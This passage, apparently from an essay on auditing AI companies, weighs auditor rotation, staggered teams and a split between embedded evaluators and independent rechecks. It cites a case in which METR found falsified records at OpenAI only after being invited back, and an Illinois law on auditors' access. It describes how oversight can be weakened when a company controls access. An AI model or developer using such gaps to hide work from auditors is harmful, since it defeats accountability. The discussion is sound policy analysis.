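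Bodkin and colleagues recommend rotating auditors, but frequent rotation means that auditors spend more of their time learning the work. If the work takes three months to learn, an auditor who leaves after a year has spent a quarter of the engagement learning it, while one who stays for three years has spent a twelfth. A company could instead stagger the changes by replacing one member of a three-person team each year, so that two would always know the work and one would still find it strange. The newcomer should probably be encouraged to write down obvious questions before the others explain why they no longer ask them.

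Having one group learn the work and another judge it would also help. Embedded evaluators could find the relevant records, explain how staff produced them and point out what was missing. A second group that had never worked inside the company could then recheck a random sample and sign the opinion. The recheck borrows from the repeat visits in Gujarat. Two groups would cost more than one, and the second might misunderstand what it sees. But they would tend to make different mistakes, as long as the second group didn't learn everything it knew from the first.

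Neither arrangement works if the company can refuse auditors access. METR learned about the falsified records because OpenAI chose to invite its researchers back for a third visit. The Illinois law will at least give auditors a legal right to the material they reasonably need.
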